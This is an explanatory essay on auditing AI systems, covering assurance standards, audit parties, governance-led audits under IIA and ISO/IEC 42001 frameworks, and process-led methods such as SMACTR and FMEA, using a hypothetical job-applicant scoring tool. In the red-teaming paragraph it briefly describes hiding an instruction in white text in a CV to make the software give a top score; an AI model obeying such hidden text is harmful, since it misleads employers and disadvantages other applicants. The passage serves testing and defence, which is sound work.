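# Governance-led, process-led and technical approaches to auditing AI systems

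## What an AI audit is and what assurance means

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. It ends in a reported conclusion, and assurance is the justified confidence that this conclusion gives the people who rely on it. Regulators use audits to check whether a system complies with the law, companies commission them to find faults early, and outside researchers carry them out to expose harm. AI auditing is a young field of study, which *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) dates to a 2014 article on auditing algorithms by Sandvig and co-authors.

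The word "audit" is much older than AI auditing, and people who use it today inherited it from different fields. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces it to the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, because Roman officials examined accounts by listening to them. Modern financial auditing dates from 1844, when the British Parliament began to require company directors to issue audited statements to investors. Safety auditing grew out of the Industrial Revolution and checks whether a business follows its own policies and the law. Social scientists use the word for a type of field experiment. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback. Financial audits are meant to let people rely on a claim, whereas the résumé study was designed to expose discrimination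 and didn't need the employers' permission. AI auditing draws on both traditions, which is one reason two people can agree that a system "needs an audit" but want different things.

Suppose an employer buys software that scores job applicants, and recruiters interview the people with the highest scores. The vendor built the software and trained it on records of past hiring. It claims that the scores do not disadvantage women or ethnic minorities. The employer cannot see how the software works, and applicants see even less, so both would like someone other than the vendor to check the claim.

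### The parts of an audit

Accountancy has the most careful description of what an audit consists of. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for professional accountants, published *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* in 2013. It is the international standard for assurance work on anything other than historical financial information, from greenhouse-gas figures to legal compliance. Accountants reserve "audit" for financial accounts, so they would strictly call a check on the scoring software an "assurance engagement". Writers on AI call it an audit, but the same structure applies.

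An audit involves three parties: the responsible party, who answers for the thing under examination; the auditor, who examines it; and the intended users, whom the auditor expects to rely on the report. The auditor cannot be the responsible party, an intended user, or the party that commissions the audit. The responsible party can commission the audit and can be one of its intended users, as long as it is not the only one. A vendor responsible for an AI system can therefore hire its own auditor, whose independence then depends on professional ethics rules and the auditor's willingness to follow them.

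In the hiring case, either the vendor or the employer could be the responsible party. The vendor is responsible for the model, and the employer is responsible for how its recruiters use the scores. Auditing the vendor is therefore different from auditing the employer, even though the software is the same, and a clean report on the vendor does not show whether the employer uses the scores as the vendor intended.

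Audit criteria are the requirements, standards or claims against which the auditor judges the evidence. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), lists published standards, statutes and regulations, and an organisation's own policies and plans as possible sources. The IAASB adds that criteria must suit the task and be available to the intended users. An auditor cannot test the claim "the software is fair" until somebody states how fairness will be measured and how fair the software is supposed to be.

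The auditor then gathers evidence by inspecting documents, observing work, asking questions, repeating calculations or re-running procedures. The IAASB distinguishes the quantity of evidence ("sufficiency") from its quality ("appropriateness"), and usually expects evidence to be persuasive rather than conclusive. Finally, the auditor writes a report with a conclusion on whether the claim is free of *material* misstatement, meaning an error or omission large enough to matter to the people relying on the claim.

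Two details of this scheme, who does the measuring and what happens when evidence is missing, matter more for AI than they may seem to. In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, the vendor measures its own software and publishes the figures, and the auditor concludes on whether those figures are right. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. A reader who sees "independently audited bias results" cannot tell which of these took place. If the vendor refuses to hand over records that the auditor needs, the auditor must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw, and may not issue a clean conclusion with a note about limited access.

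### Who audits whom

ISO sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. A first-party audit is an internal one, such as a check by the vendor's own audit team. In a second-party audit, a customer or another outside party with an interest examines a supplier, as the employer might before renewing its contract. Third-party audits include certification audits and those that a statute or regulator requires. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes much the same convention, and counts an audit as second-party if the contractual counterparty or anyone it hires carries it out.

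Writers on AI have not kept to it. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses "second party" for a contractor working for the developer, and reserves "third party" for organisations with no contract at all. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) counts a different team inside the same company as a second party. *AI auditing* (2024) drops the numbers and calls any auditor with a contract "internal", including the "independent auditors" whom the EU's Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) looks instead at safeguards against conflicts of interest and at access to the system. The result is that two quite ordinary audits of the scoring software change their names from one author to the next:

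| Source | A consultancy that the vendor hires | University researchers with no contract and no inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues | Third party, though perhaps not "external" | External oversight, but by convention not an audit |
| *Addressing the regulatory gap* | Second party | Third party |
| *AI auditing* | Internal auditor | External auditor |
| *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* | Self-assessment, unless robust safeguards exist | By convention not an audit |

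The most useful definition of a third-party audit is an audit by a body independent of both the developer and the user of the system. Whether a consultancy paid by the vendor meets that definition depends on the contract. Raji and colleagues sensibly recommend putting little weight on the label and asking instead who chose the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see, and who gets to read the report.

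The arrangement matters because auditors with more access tend to have less credibility. Internal auditors can usually see the records and speak to the staff, but outsiders do not regard their findings as independent. This is partly because companies rarely share the results, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?*. Auditors with no tie to the company struggle to obtain the information they need for a thorough investigation.

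### Evaluations, red-teaming, impact assessments and certificates

People often use "audit" for several other activities that produce information about AI systems. *Evaluation* is the broadest of the terms for these activities. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies it to any systematic assessment of a system's capabilities, behaviour, safety or effects in the world, but notes that some people mean only benchmark tests, in which the system answers a fixed set of questions. In *Audit Cards* (2025), the evaluation is the test run on the model during an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four terms. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, while evaluation measures or characterises a system or an organisation. An assessment involves either or both, and an audit is an assessment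 in which a qualified party works systematically from evidence to provide assurance.

An engineer who runs ten thousand old applications through the scoring software and tabulates the scores by sex is doing an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when an auditor judges the table against a stated criterion and reports a conclusion to people who will act on it, though the engineer's arithmetic may be the same in both cases.

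A red-team exercise is an evaluation in which the testers play the adversary. The 2023 US executive order on AI (since revoked), as quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". A red team might hide an instruction in a CV, in white text on a white page, to see whether the software awards it a top score. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists. If every attack fails, the team has learned something about how hard the software is to fool, but it has not measured how the software treats ordinary applicants, and there may have been no agreed standard for the software to pass or fail.

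An impact assessment starts from a more open question than an audit does. Raji and colleagues describe it as a reflection, usually carried out by the organisation itself, on what might follow from deploying the system, including the trade-offs involved, whereas an audit compares the product with clearly stated expectations. In its impact assessment, the employer could reasonably ask whether it should score applicants by machine at all. An auditor with a fixed set of criteria normally would not ask that, but might well check whether the employer did the assessment and whether anybody acted on it.

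An audit may result in a certificate. ISO defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. That assurance covers only those requirements, so a sound certificate for the vendor's quality management may give an applicant no information about the scores. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary of conformity assessment, reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, conveys assurance but does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee.

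The IAASB also excludes two services that can look much like an audit from outside. One is consulting, where the work is generally for the client's use and benefit. The other is an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, in which the accountant agrees the tests with the client in advance and reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. A firm that runs the bias calculation a vendor asked for and returns only the numbers has done something close to the second. Accountants who write such reports must avoid misusing the words "audit" and "assurance". AI auditing has had no agreed rule of this kind, and Mökander reports the complaint that, without agreed standards, outsiders find it hard to verify a company's claim that its systems have been audited.

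*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two terms differently. It uses "audit" for evaluating only a system's outcomes, and "assurance" for evaluating both the outcomes and the processes behind them. It also associates audits with finding fault after deployment, and assurance with constructive work throughout a system's life. It acknowledges that other researchers use "audit" for all of this.

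Kim and colleagues present their distinction as borrowed from business accounting, but it does not match the IAASB's scheme very well. In that scheme, an audit of financial statements is itself an assurance engagement, and an auditor can also give assurance on the effectiveness of a company's internal controls, which is a matter of process. The constructive side of Kim and colleagues' definition also fits poorly. An assurance report may contain recommendations, but the auditor has to keep them clearly separate from the conclusion, and an assessor who has helped the vendor repair its software is not well placed to judge the repair. It seems better to use "audit" for the examination, whatever it examines, and "assurance" for the confidence that results, because one can then ask how much assurance any audit gives.

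### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance by how much engagement risk the auditor accepts. The IAASB uses this term for the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion when the claim is materially wrong. For *reasonable* assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce this risk to an acceptably low level, though not to zero. For *limited* assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk.

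The wording of the conclusion shows whether the auditor is giving reasonable or limited assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor states that "in our opinion" the vendor has complied with the criteria in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor states only that, based on the work done, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the vendor has failed to comply. The two conclusions sound alike to a lay reader, but an auditor can reach the second without having examined the vendor very closely. A limited-assurance report must therefore also describe the work done and warn that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

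Reasonable and limited assurance differ in the kind of work the auditor does as well as the amount. Suppose the vendor claims that its scores met a published fairness threshold from January to June. An auditor aiming at reasonable assurance would assess how that claim could be materially wrong, such as through missing records or a faulty formula, and design a test for each possibility. The tests might include recalculating the results from the original logs and tracing individual applications through to their scores. An auditor aiming at limited assurance would identify the areas where an error is likely, make inquiries, check whether the figures are consistent, and investigate further if something looked wrong.

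Limited assurance can mean anything from a barely more than inconsequential increase in the reader's confidence to just short of reasonable assurance, so two limited-assurance reports on the same software can justify quite different levels of confidence. The IAASB acknowledges that in some cases a wrong conclusion would do so much harm that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful. It also says that an auditor who set out to give reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance just because they could not get the evidence. For developers of the most capable models, Brundage and colleagues propose a separate four-level scale, based partly on how much the auditor has to take the company's word.

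### Whether a control exists and whether it works

Much audit evidence concerns controls, which are rules, checks or safeguards meant to prevent, detect or correct failures. Suppose the employer requires a recruiter to review every application with a low score before anyone rejects it. An auditor can ask three separate questions about this rule, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

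The auditor can assess the design of the rule that recruiters review the software's rejections by asking whether it would catch wrongful ones if followed. It would not if the screen shows recruiters the score but hides the application. The auditor can also check implementation, which means whether the rule exists outside the policy document. For reasonable assurance, the IAASB requires the auditor to do more than ask the staff in charge, such as watching a recruiter carry out a review. Operating effectiveness means whether the control worked in practice over a period. To test this, the auditor might sample rejections from across six months and check whether a review came before each one, how long it took, and how often the reviewer disagreed with the software. The control would fail this test if the log showed one recruiter clearing four hundred rejections in ten minutes.

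Under ISAE 3000, an auditor seeking reasonable assurance must examine the design and implementation of the relevant controls over how the organisation prepares the information being assessed. The auditor must also test whether those controls operated effectively if they plan to rely on them, or if no other procedure can provide enough evidence. The second condition could easily arise with AI systems. If the vendor's logs are the only record of the scores the software gave, the auditor cannot check past scores against anything else and must test whether the controls protecting the logs were working. For limited assurance, the auditor need only consider the process the vendor used to prepare its figures.

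### Three families of audit

AI audits also differ in what the auditor examines. A governance-led audit examines the organisation's policies, responsibilities, decision rights and oversight of AI. A process-led audit examines how people designed, built, approved, released and monitored one system. A technical audit tests the system's data, model or outputs directly.

Faced with the scoring software, the three kinds of auditor would ask different questions:

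- The governance-led auditor would ask who has the authority to approve, restrict or withdraw the software, and whether that person gets the information needed to use it.
- The process-led auditor would ask whether the vendor and the employer carried out the checks that this software was supposed to go through, before release and since.
- The technical auditor would ask whether the software gives systematically lower scores to some groups of applicants than to others who are equally qualified.

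The division goes back to a simpler one, in which Mökander separates *narrow* conceptions of AI auditing, which focus on the technology, from *broad* ones, which focus on process. In a narrow audit, the auditor repeatedly feeds inputs to a system and studies the outputs. This works well for finding unlawful discrimination, and an outsider can often do it without the developer's approval. In a broad audit, the auditor examines how the developer governs itself, builds its software and manages quality. This can show why a system misbehaves, for example because the developer trained it on unrepresentative data or tested it badly. Mökander considers the two compatible and argues that the broader procedures should include input-output tests.

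Mökander's broad category, however, includes both a board's oversight of AI risk and a data team's validation records. The first is evidence of how a company is governed, and the second is evidence of how a team developed a system. Separating governance-led from process-led audits helps keep these distinct, which matters because a well-governed vendor can rush one product and a careful team can work in a poorly governed company.

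Mökander, with Schuett, Kirk and Floridi, also proposed dividing audits of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, into three layers. Governance audits examine the company that develops the model. Model audits examine the model after its initial training and before release, for qualities such as performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness. Application audits continuously monitor the products that other firms build on the model, to see whether they comply with the law and what effects they have.

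These layers do not match the three families one to one. In Mökander and colleagues' scheme, a governance audit reviews the company's governance structures, creates a documentary trail of how it developed the model, and maps who is responsible for what. The first and last tasks are governance-led, while the documentary trail is process-led. Model and application audits are both mainly technical, and differ in where in the supply chain the auditor works. That difference matters when one company trains a general model and hundreds of others adapt it, but less so for the applicant-scoring software, which one vendor built for one purpose.

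These schemes are all conventions. Mökander and colleagues say the boundaries between their own layers overlap and could be drawn elsewhere, but that the distinctions are still useful for identifying different risks. The three families are likewise an analytical aid, and real frameworks mix them. Brundage and colleagues, for example, include a company's digital systems, hardware and governance practices in the scope of frontier audits. The families overlap most easily on training data. A governance-led auditor might ask who authorised the use of the vendor's old hiring records, while a process-led auditor might ask whether anyone checked them for gaps before training began. A technical auditor would analyse the records themselves to count who is missing.

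## Governance-led audits: examining the organisation

A governance-led auditor examines whether anyone in an organisation is responsible for checking its AI systems and has the power to stop them, and whether that person does either in practice. The auditor mostly reads registers and minutes and interviews staff, and may finish without running a model. Internal auditors, who report to the board rather than to the managers they examine, do much of this work, and outside certification bodies do a version of it.

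Suppose the employer that bought the applicant-scoring software is a retailer whose board has asked internal audit whether the company has the software under control. The audit criteria are the retailer's own AI policy, which requires the head of human resources to approve any use of automated scoring and any change to the cut-off for low-scoring applications. The policy also limits the gap in scores between groups and requires a quarterly bias report to the board's risk committee.

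### From the inventory to the report

The auditor begins with a list of the AI systems in use. Weaver's *AI Is Here*, a guide from an accounting firm, suggests recording each system's name, the process it supports, the type of decision it makes and its owner. It also advises talking to department heads, because AI is often included in tools that a company bought for another purpose. The IIA's *The Catalyst for Strong AI Governance*, an article from the Institute of Internal Auditors, relays similar advice from the consultancy PwC to keep a "living inventory". The retailer probably has a register already, but the auditor should compare it with purchase records and software licences. The register might include the scoring software but omit a ranking feature that the vendor switched on in an update. If a system is missing from the register, the later controls probably haven't been applied to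 it either, since most of them start from the register.

Next, the auditor works out who may approve, restrict or withdraw each system. *Internal Audit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Business Processes*, by Tortosa Illana, Ausín Sánchez and colleagues at the Institute of Internal Auditors of Spain, contains the most detailed public programme for this. Auditors following it review the organisational structure, read the job descriptions and CVs of the people in charge, and check whether the budget covers the work. They also check for segregation of duties, meaning that nobody who builds or runs a system also signs it off. Someone with formal authority may still be unable to use it in practice. The retailer's head of human resources may have the authority to suspend the scoring software, but if the company has kept no staff who could read applications by hand, suspending it would stop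 recruitment altogether.

Policies come next, followed by board minutes. Minutes are easy to read badly, because a record that the committee discussed AI risk proves only that a discussion took place. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose more demanding tests. They wrote them for developers of the most capable models, but the tests work just as well for a retailer:

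- Find documented cases in which the company's safety framework stopped a decision or materially changed it.
- Search unredacted minutes for a system that went live despite an unresolved concern or a dissenting view.
- Compare actual decisions with the numerical limits that the company set for itself.

Suppose the retailer's risk committee "noted" the bias report at all four of its meetings last year, and the third report showed a gap above the policy's limit. The company followed its reporting rule, but the committee did nothing about the breach. An auditor who checked only that four reports had arrived would miss this failure.

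Interviews help the auditor find out what people do when no policy is in front of them. Asking a recruiter to go through the last change to the cut-off is more useful than asking whether changes need approval, since most people can answer the second question correctly from memory. Gomez and colleagues class interviews, walkthroughs and incident records as operational information, and argue that an auditor has no other way to detect a gap between documented processes and real behaviour. They note that companies are wary of sharing this information because it can reveal how teams bypass their own controls.

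The auditor then traces decisions through the records, starting from the changes themselves rather than the approvals. Suppose the software's log shows twelve changes to the cut-off in a year. The auditor looks for an approval for each and finds nine, two of which the head of human resources signed after the change had taken effect. The retailer therefore followed its rule for seven of the twelve changes. An auditor who started from the approvals folder would have found nine forms, seven of them in order, and missed the three changes that had no approval. Changes to the cut-off are rare enough that the auditor can trace all of them, but the auditor has to sample the thousands of individual rejections.

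Finally, the auditor reports the control failures. In an example finding from Gomez and colleagues, a company's incident logs keep too little of each conversation for investigators to work out what went wrong, because routine deletion has already removed the data. The finding includes a medium risk rating, the problem's likely impact, a recommendation to keep flagged sessions for longer (90 days, for example), management's response and the team responsible. Auditors later return to look for evidence that the company has fixed the problem.

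Tortosa Illana and colleagues add that the auditor must work out whether a deficiency comes from a control's design or its operation. The retailer's three missing approvals are failures of operation. If the software also lets any recruiter change the cut-off without approval, the design is faulty too, and a reminder about the policy will not help much. The board cannot tell from either finding whether the scores are fair.

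### What the Institute of Internal Auditors asks for

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the global professional association for internal auditors, publishes the *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework*, which The IIA (2024) describes as practical guidance. The framework covers governance, management and internal audit. These three parts follow the association's Three Lines Model, which divides responsibility between the board, the managers, and the auditors who check on them independently. In Weaver's summary, governance means setting policies and ethical boundaries, management means building and using AI responsibly, and internal audit gives assurance and advice on both.

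The IIA's *Global Perspectives* (2021) set out an earlier version with three components (AI strategy, governance and "the human factor") and seven elements, including cyber resilience, AI competencies and data quality. The current version makes it easier to ask who was responsible for something.

Auditors can use the IIA's 2024 framework to assess a company's AI strategy and the maturity of its governance, identify risks, and evaluate controls over data, algorithms and cybersecurity. The framework comes with a checklist that the IIA calls a quick-start guide and expects auditors to adapt. The IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* include separate questionnaires on the board's oversight of AI and on management's risks and controls.

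The IIA framework does not set a pass mark. Two audit teams can both follow it and test quite different controls, so knowing that a company "was audited under the IIA framework" is of little use without knowing which controls the team chose. Outsiders also can't easily look the framework up, because The IIA's *Demystifying AI* (2024) lists it as a resource for members only. This is a minor problem for the company's own board, which can ask its auditors what they did, but it would be a serious one if the company used the audit to reassure job applicants.

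The IIA says the framework emphasises reasonable assurance, which depends on access. Gomez and colleagues hold that an internal auditor can offer only limited assurance below a minimum level of access. The retailer's auditor can see every approval inside the company but may not see how the vendor built the model. Tortosa Illana and colleagues insist that a company stays responsible for risks it has outsourced. They suggest obtaining a SOC 2 report, in which the vendor's auditor reports on the vendor's controls, and adding internal controls to complement it. The retailer's auditor could then reach different levels of assurance for the company's part of the system and the vendor's part, and ought to report them separately.

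### ISO/IEC 42001 and the bodies that certify against it

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the first international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation directs its work on AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* identifies clauses 4 to 10 as the part that auditors test. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001*, the standard covers impact assessment and life-cycle control for each AI system, staff competence, internal audit, management review, and corrective action when something fails.

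An annex lists controls, several of which are described in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The organisation must have an AI policy, define and allocate roles, and give people a way to report concerns. It must also justify including or excluding each control. Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate but operate different controls, so a careful customer would ask for the list of exclusions.

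The value of certification depends on the certifier, and a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for certifiers. ISO (2025) published it in July of that year as an AI supplement to its general rules for bodies that certify management systems. Most of the added rules concern independence and competence. In the final draft, ISO (2025) barred certifiers from advising their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Certifiers also may not carry out a client's internal audits, or get round the ban by calling the work an "inspection" or "assessment". They may teach public courses if they stick to generic, publicly available material.

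Under the draft, the certifier has to assemble a team with all the necessary knowledge, since one person may not have it. The team must understand the technical area, which covers both the type of AI and its use. Knowing image recognition in factories would not be enough to audit a company that scores job applications. According to the contents listed by ISO (2025), the published edition also has rules on conflicts of interest, the scope of certification, how much time an audit should take, and surveillance after the certificate is issued. These rules limit some conflicts of interest, but the client still pays the certifier, as is normal in commercial certification.

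### What a certificate means for any one system

If the vendor of the scoring software holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an independent body has found that the vendor's management system, within a stated scope, conforms to the standard. The certificate does not establish that the software is accurate or treats men and women alike, or that the certifier ever tested it. The scope might not even include the team that built the software. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) explains that the standard governs whether an organisation has an impact-assessment procedure, "not what a model does when tested". It identifies the same limit in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which is widely used US guidance.

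Standards bodies had to deal with this confusion long before AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Auditor Handbook* (2020) warns companies not to use its management-system marks in a way that suggests a product conforms to a standard. A company may say that it made the product in a plant with a certified management system. By analogy, the vendor could fairly say "developed by a company with a certified AI management system", but "ISO 42001-certified hiring software" would mislead.

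In principle, a vendor could assess its software, find that older applicants score lower, decide that it can tolerate the risk, record its reasons and keep its certificate. The management system would have worked as intended, because people assessed the risk and made a decision, and the records identify them. Older applicants would be no better off, although a regulator or court would find it much easier to establish what the vendor knew.

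The vendor needs a different kind of certification to make a claim about the product itself. ISO allows a product certification scheme to take an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account, so that the certifier doesn't have to check the same processes twice. The scheme would still need criteria for the software.

### A year inside AstraZeneca

Little research has been published on what happens inside a company during a governance-led audit. In the best-known study, *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), Mökander and Floridi spent 12 months observing and analysing the internal activities of the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based AI audit. This type of audit assesses an organisation's behaviour against moral principles or norms, so it is broader than a check on legal compliance.

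Mökander and Floridi found that the main difficulties at AstraZeneca were those that large organisations have always had with governance. The company had to get decentralised parts of the business to apply the same standards, decide what the audit should cover, communicate internally and manage change, and measure actual outcomes. Earlier research had concentrated on metrics and ways of visualising results.

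The scope of the audit is hard to set because it depends on how "AI" is defined. A narrow definition lets a team avoid the audit by describing its model as statistics, while a broad one covers so many spreadsheets and simple rules that the auditors cannot examine any of them properly. The retailer would have to decide whether to include an old keyword filter that discards CVs before they reach the scoring software, since the filter is hardly AI but may reject more people than the model does.

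Measuring whether a governance audit improved outcomes is harder still. A company can count the policies it has written or the staff it has trained, but these counts only measure activity. To show improvement, it would need to know how often its AI systems caused harm before and after the audit, and to rule out other reasons for any change. Serious failures are rare enough in most companies that a year of observation might not include any.

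The study provides good evidence about whether such an audit is feasible and where difficulties arise. It can't show that the audit made AstraZeneca's systems safer, because it followed only one company, which had agreed to be observed, and had no unaudited company for comparison. It does complicate a claim by Gomez and colleagues, who rate governance-level audits as the cheapest and least disruptive kind because auditors rely on interviews, documents and walkthroughs. That may be true of the auditor's own work, but getting a large company to the point where it has consistent records to examine is probably a much bigger job than the audit.

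### From accountability to safety

Why would anyone expect an examination of committees and approvals to protect the people an AI system affects? The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Many harms from AI systems arise because nobody was required to check for them.
2. Organisations that hold somebody accountable do check.
3. Therefore, auditing accountability reduces harm.

The conclusion also relies on the unstated premises that an audit makes an organisation more accountable and that checking for problems leads to fixing them.

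Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the AI audit firm Eticas, call governance "the primary failure mode in real incidents". In their view, systems discriminate "because no process required fairness validation before deployment", not because bias is unsolvable. They base their taxonomy on audits of more than fifty systems in twelve sectors, but they don't report how many of those systems caused harm or how often a missing requirement was the cause. They also declare a commercial interest, since Eticas sells audits. Their claim is plausible, but so far it rests on expert testimony rather than measurement.

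To establish it, researchers would need a set of incidents that no auditor had selected, such as every upheld complaint to a regulator over several years. For each one, they would have to decide which of four things happened:

- nobody had to check;
- somebody had to check but didn't;
- somebody checked and missed the problem;
- somebody found the problem and the company went ahead anyway.

Only the first fits the claim exactly, although people might loosely call the second and fourth governance failures too. The researchers would also need to examine similar systems that had caused no known harm. If 70 of 100 harmful systems had no required fairness check, and the same was true of 70 of 100 harmless ones, the missing requirement would not distinguish the two groups. A guess could not replace those figures.

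The second premise is only sometimes true. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit-reporting company Equifax, which suffered a large data breach in 2017. Investigators found that it had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. Accountability can even discourage checking, because a manager who commissions a bias test may create a written record of a problem they then have to fix or explain. A named owner is more likely to check if the policy specifies which test to run and by when, and if somebody notices when the test isn't run.

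One unstated premise, that audits make organisations more accountable, has some support in how internal auditors work, since they report to the board and check whether managers have acted. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for AI, and AstraZeneca's difficulty measuring outcomes suggests why. A company with many subsidiaries could run a decent test by auditing a randomly chosen half of them first. It could then compare how many systems each half put into use without a required assessment, and later how many upheld complaints each half received. Complaints are the measure that matters, but those figures might take years to collect, while the count of unassessed systems would be available within months.

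Whether checks lead to repairs depends on the harm. The case for governance-led audits is strongest where a test exists and is easy to run, but nobody has been responsible for running it. For example, a company that holds data on applicants' sex can check for unequal selection rates in hiring with a spreadsheet. The case is much weaker for harms that nobody yet knows how to test for, because an accountable manager can order a check and receive a clean result even though the harm is present. Governance-led auditing therefore plausibly reduces neglect, but its overall effect on harm is unproven.

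### When the paperwork and the practice part company

The main objection to governance-led audits is that a company can keep excellent paperwork that has little to do with how it behaves. Policies are easy to write, and a company that expects an auditor to read them has a strong incentive to write good ones. The audit might even make matters worse if staff spend their time on documents rather than on the system, or if the board stops asking questions after a clean report.

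The standard advice is that auditors should test whether controls work in practice as well as read the documents. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits of operations found that people systematically failed to follow documented procedures. This supports the advice, because reading the manuals alone would have missed the problem. But part of their evidence is the US aviation regulator's account of its response to an in-flight incident in January 2024, and an audit is less useful if it exposes such a gap only after an accident.

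The reply also works better for some kinds of empty paperwork than for others. Missing approvals and backdated forms leave traces in system logs, which are harder to alter than a policy. But a control that people carry out on time and without thought leaves a perfect record. At the retailer, seven of the twelve changes to the cut-off had an approval dated before the change. Suppose the auditor finds that none of those seven came with figures on how the new cut-off would affect different groups, and that the head of human resources has never refused a request. The records would still show that the control operated all seven times, even though it may have achieved nothing.

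A record without refusals is inconclusive, because all seven requests might have been sensible. The auditor would need to know whether any of them widened the gap between groups, and if the company never calculated that, interviews won't reveal it. The auditor can still report that the head of human resources approved the changes without the information needed to judge them, and recommend that future requests include it. To find out whether the past changes kept anyone from getting a job interview, somebody has to go back to the applications and calculate the effects.

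## Process-led audits: examining how a system is built and run

The retailer's approval forms show who allowed a change to the applicant-scoring software. But most of the choices that shape the scores came earlier, when the vendor decided which hiring records to train on, what counted as a good hire, and which groups to compare when testing. A process-led auditor follows one system through decisions like these and checks what people did against the steps they should have taken.

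### SMACTR, from scoping to reflection

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed SMACTR, a framework for companies to audit their own products before launch. Its stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Auditors assess the product against the company's declared AI principles. The paper describes this work as necessarily "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". It illustrates the framework with two invented products, a tool that screens reports of child abuse and a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile.

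During scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could harm, but barely examine the system itself. The product team supplies its requirements document and a statement of the principles it has committed to. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which covers the likely harms and how severe they could be. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part, because developers have trouble noticing their own assumptions. For the hiring software, the requirements document might show whether the vendor designed the scores to decide who gets an interview, or only to set the order in which recruiters read all the applications.

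During mapping, the auditors draw up a stakeholder map of who worked on the system, a contact list, a map of the development process and an overview of the engineering. They also review the design history, interview staff and write up what they learn. Interviews can reveal decisions that each looked reasonable to the person who made them but combine badly. For example, one engineer at the vendor might delete applications with missing dates to clean the data, while another uses unbroken employment as a sign of reliability. They may not realise that together they have removed many of the people who took time out to care for children and marked down the rest.

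Auditors use a checklist to collect "artifacts", the documents that the development work should have produced. Two of the most useful are the datasheet, which records where a dataset came from and whom it covers, and the model card, which records a model's intended use and its performance for different groups. In the photo-booth example, the datasheet shows a fairly even split between women and men, but 78% of the people are 45 or younger, so the auditors know to test older faces. When documents are missing, as they often are, Raji and colleagues let auditors require the team to write them afterwards, but a datasheet written for the audit shows what the engineers remember now, not whether anybody checked the data before training.

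In the testing stage, the auditors try inputs designed to provoke failures. They record the results and make a chart that rates each ethical risk as high, medium or low based on its likelihood and severity. If they quickly find a fault that the vendor had long missed, the vendor needs to fix its test procedure as well as the software.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles. They update the risk analysis, agree a mitigation plan with the engineers, and write a summary report. They also compile an algorithmic design history file, which lets a later reader reconstruct the key decisions. Raji and colleagues borrowed this file from medical-device makers, who must keep one under US federal rules. SMACTR doesn't set a threshold for how close the results for two groups have to be. In the invented cases, the photo booth could go ahead after retraining and some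 design changes, while the company might delay or cancel the child-abuse tool.

Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. They also leave open which systems deserve an audit, so a company could apply SMACTR faithfully to its photo booths and never audit its child-abuse screening tool.

### Scoring what could go wrong

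The auditors use a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from safety engineering, to help choose their tests. They begin it during mapping and revise it after testing. They list the ways the system could fail, with the causes and effects of each failure and the controls that should prevent or reveal it. To decide which failures to deal with first, auditors using the traditional method rate each one from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, multiply the three ratings, and start with the highest product. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) describes this method and rejects it.

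An analysis of the scoring software might include these failures:

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software marks down applicants who took a career break to care for children | 8 | 5 | 7 | 280 |
| An update stops the software reading the accessible application form, so everyone who used it scores zero | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Rejection emails address applicants by the wrong name | 2 | 5 | 6 | 60 |

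The career-break failure is hard to detect because each score looks normal on its own. The form failure is more severe because it shuts out many disabled applicants altogether. But it is easier to catch, since the vendor tests the form before each update and a run of zeros would soon stand out in the log.

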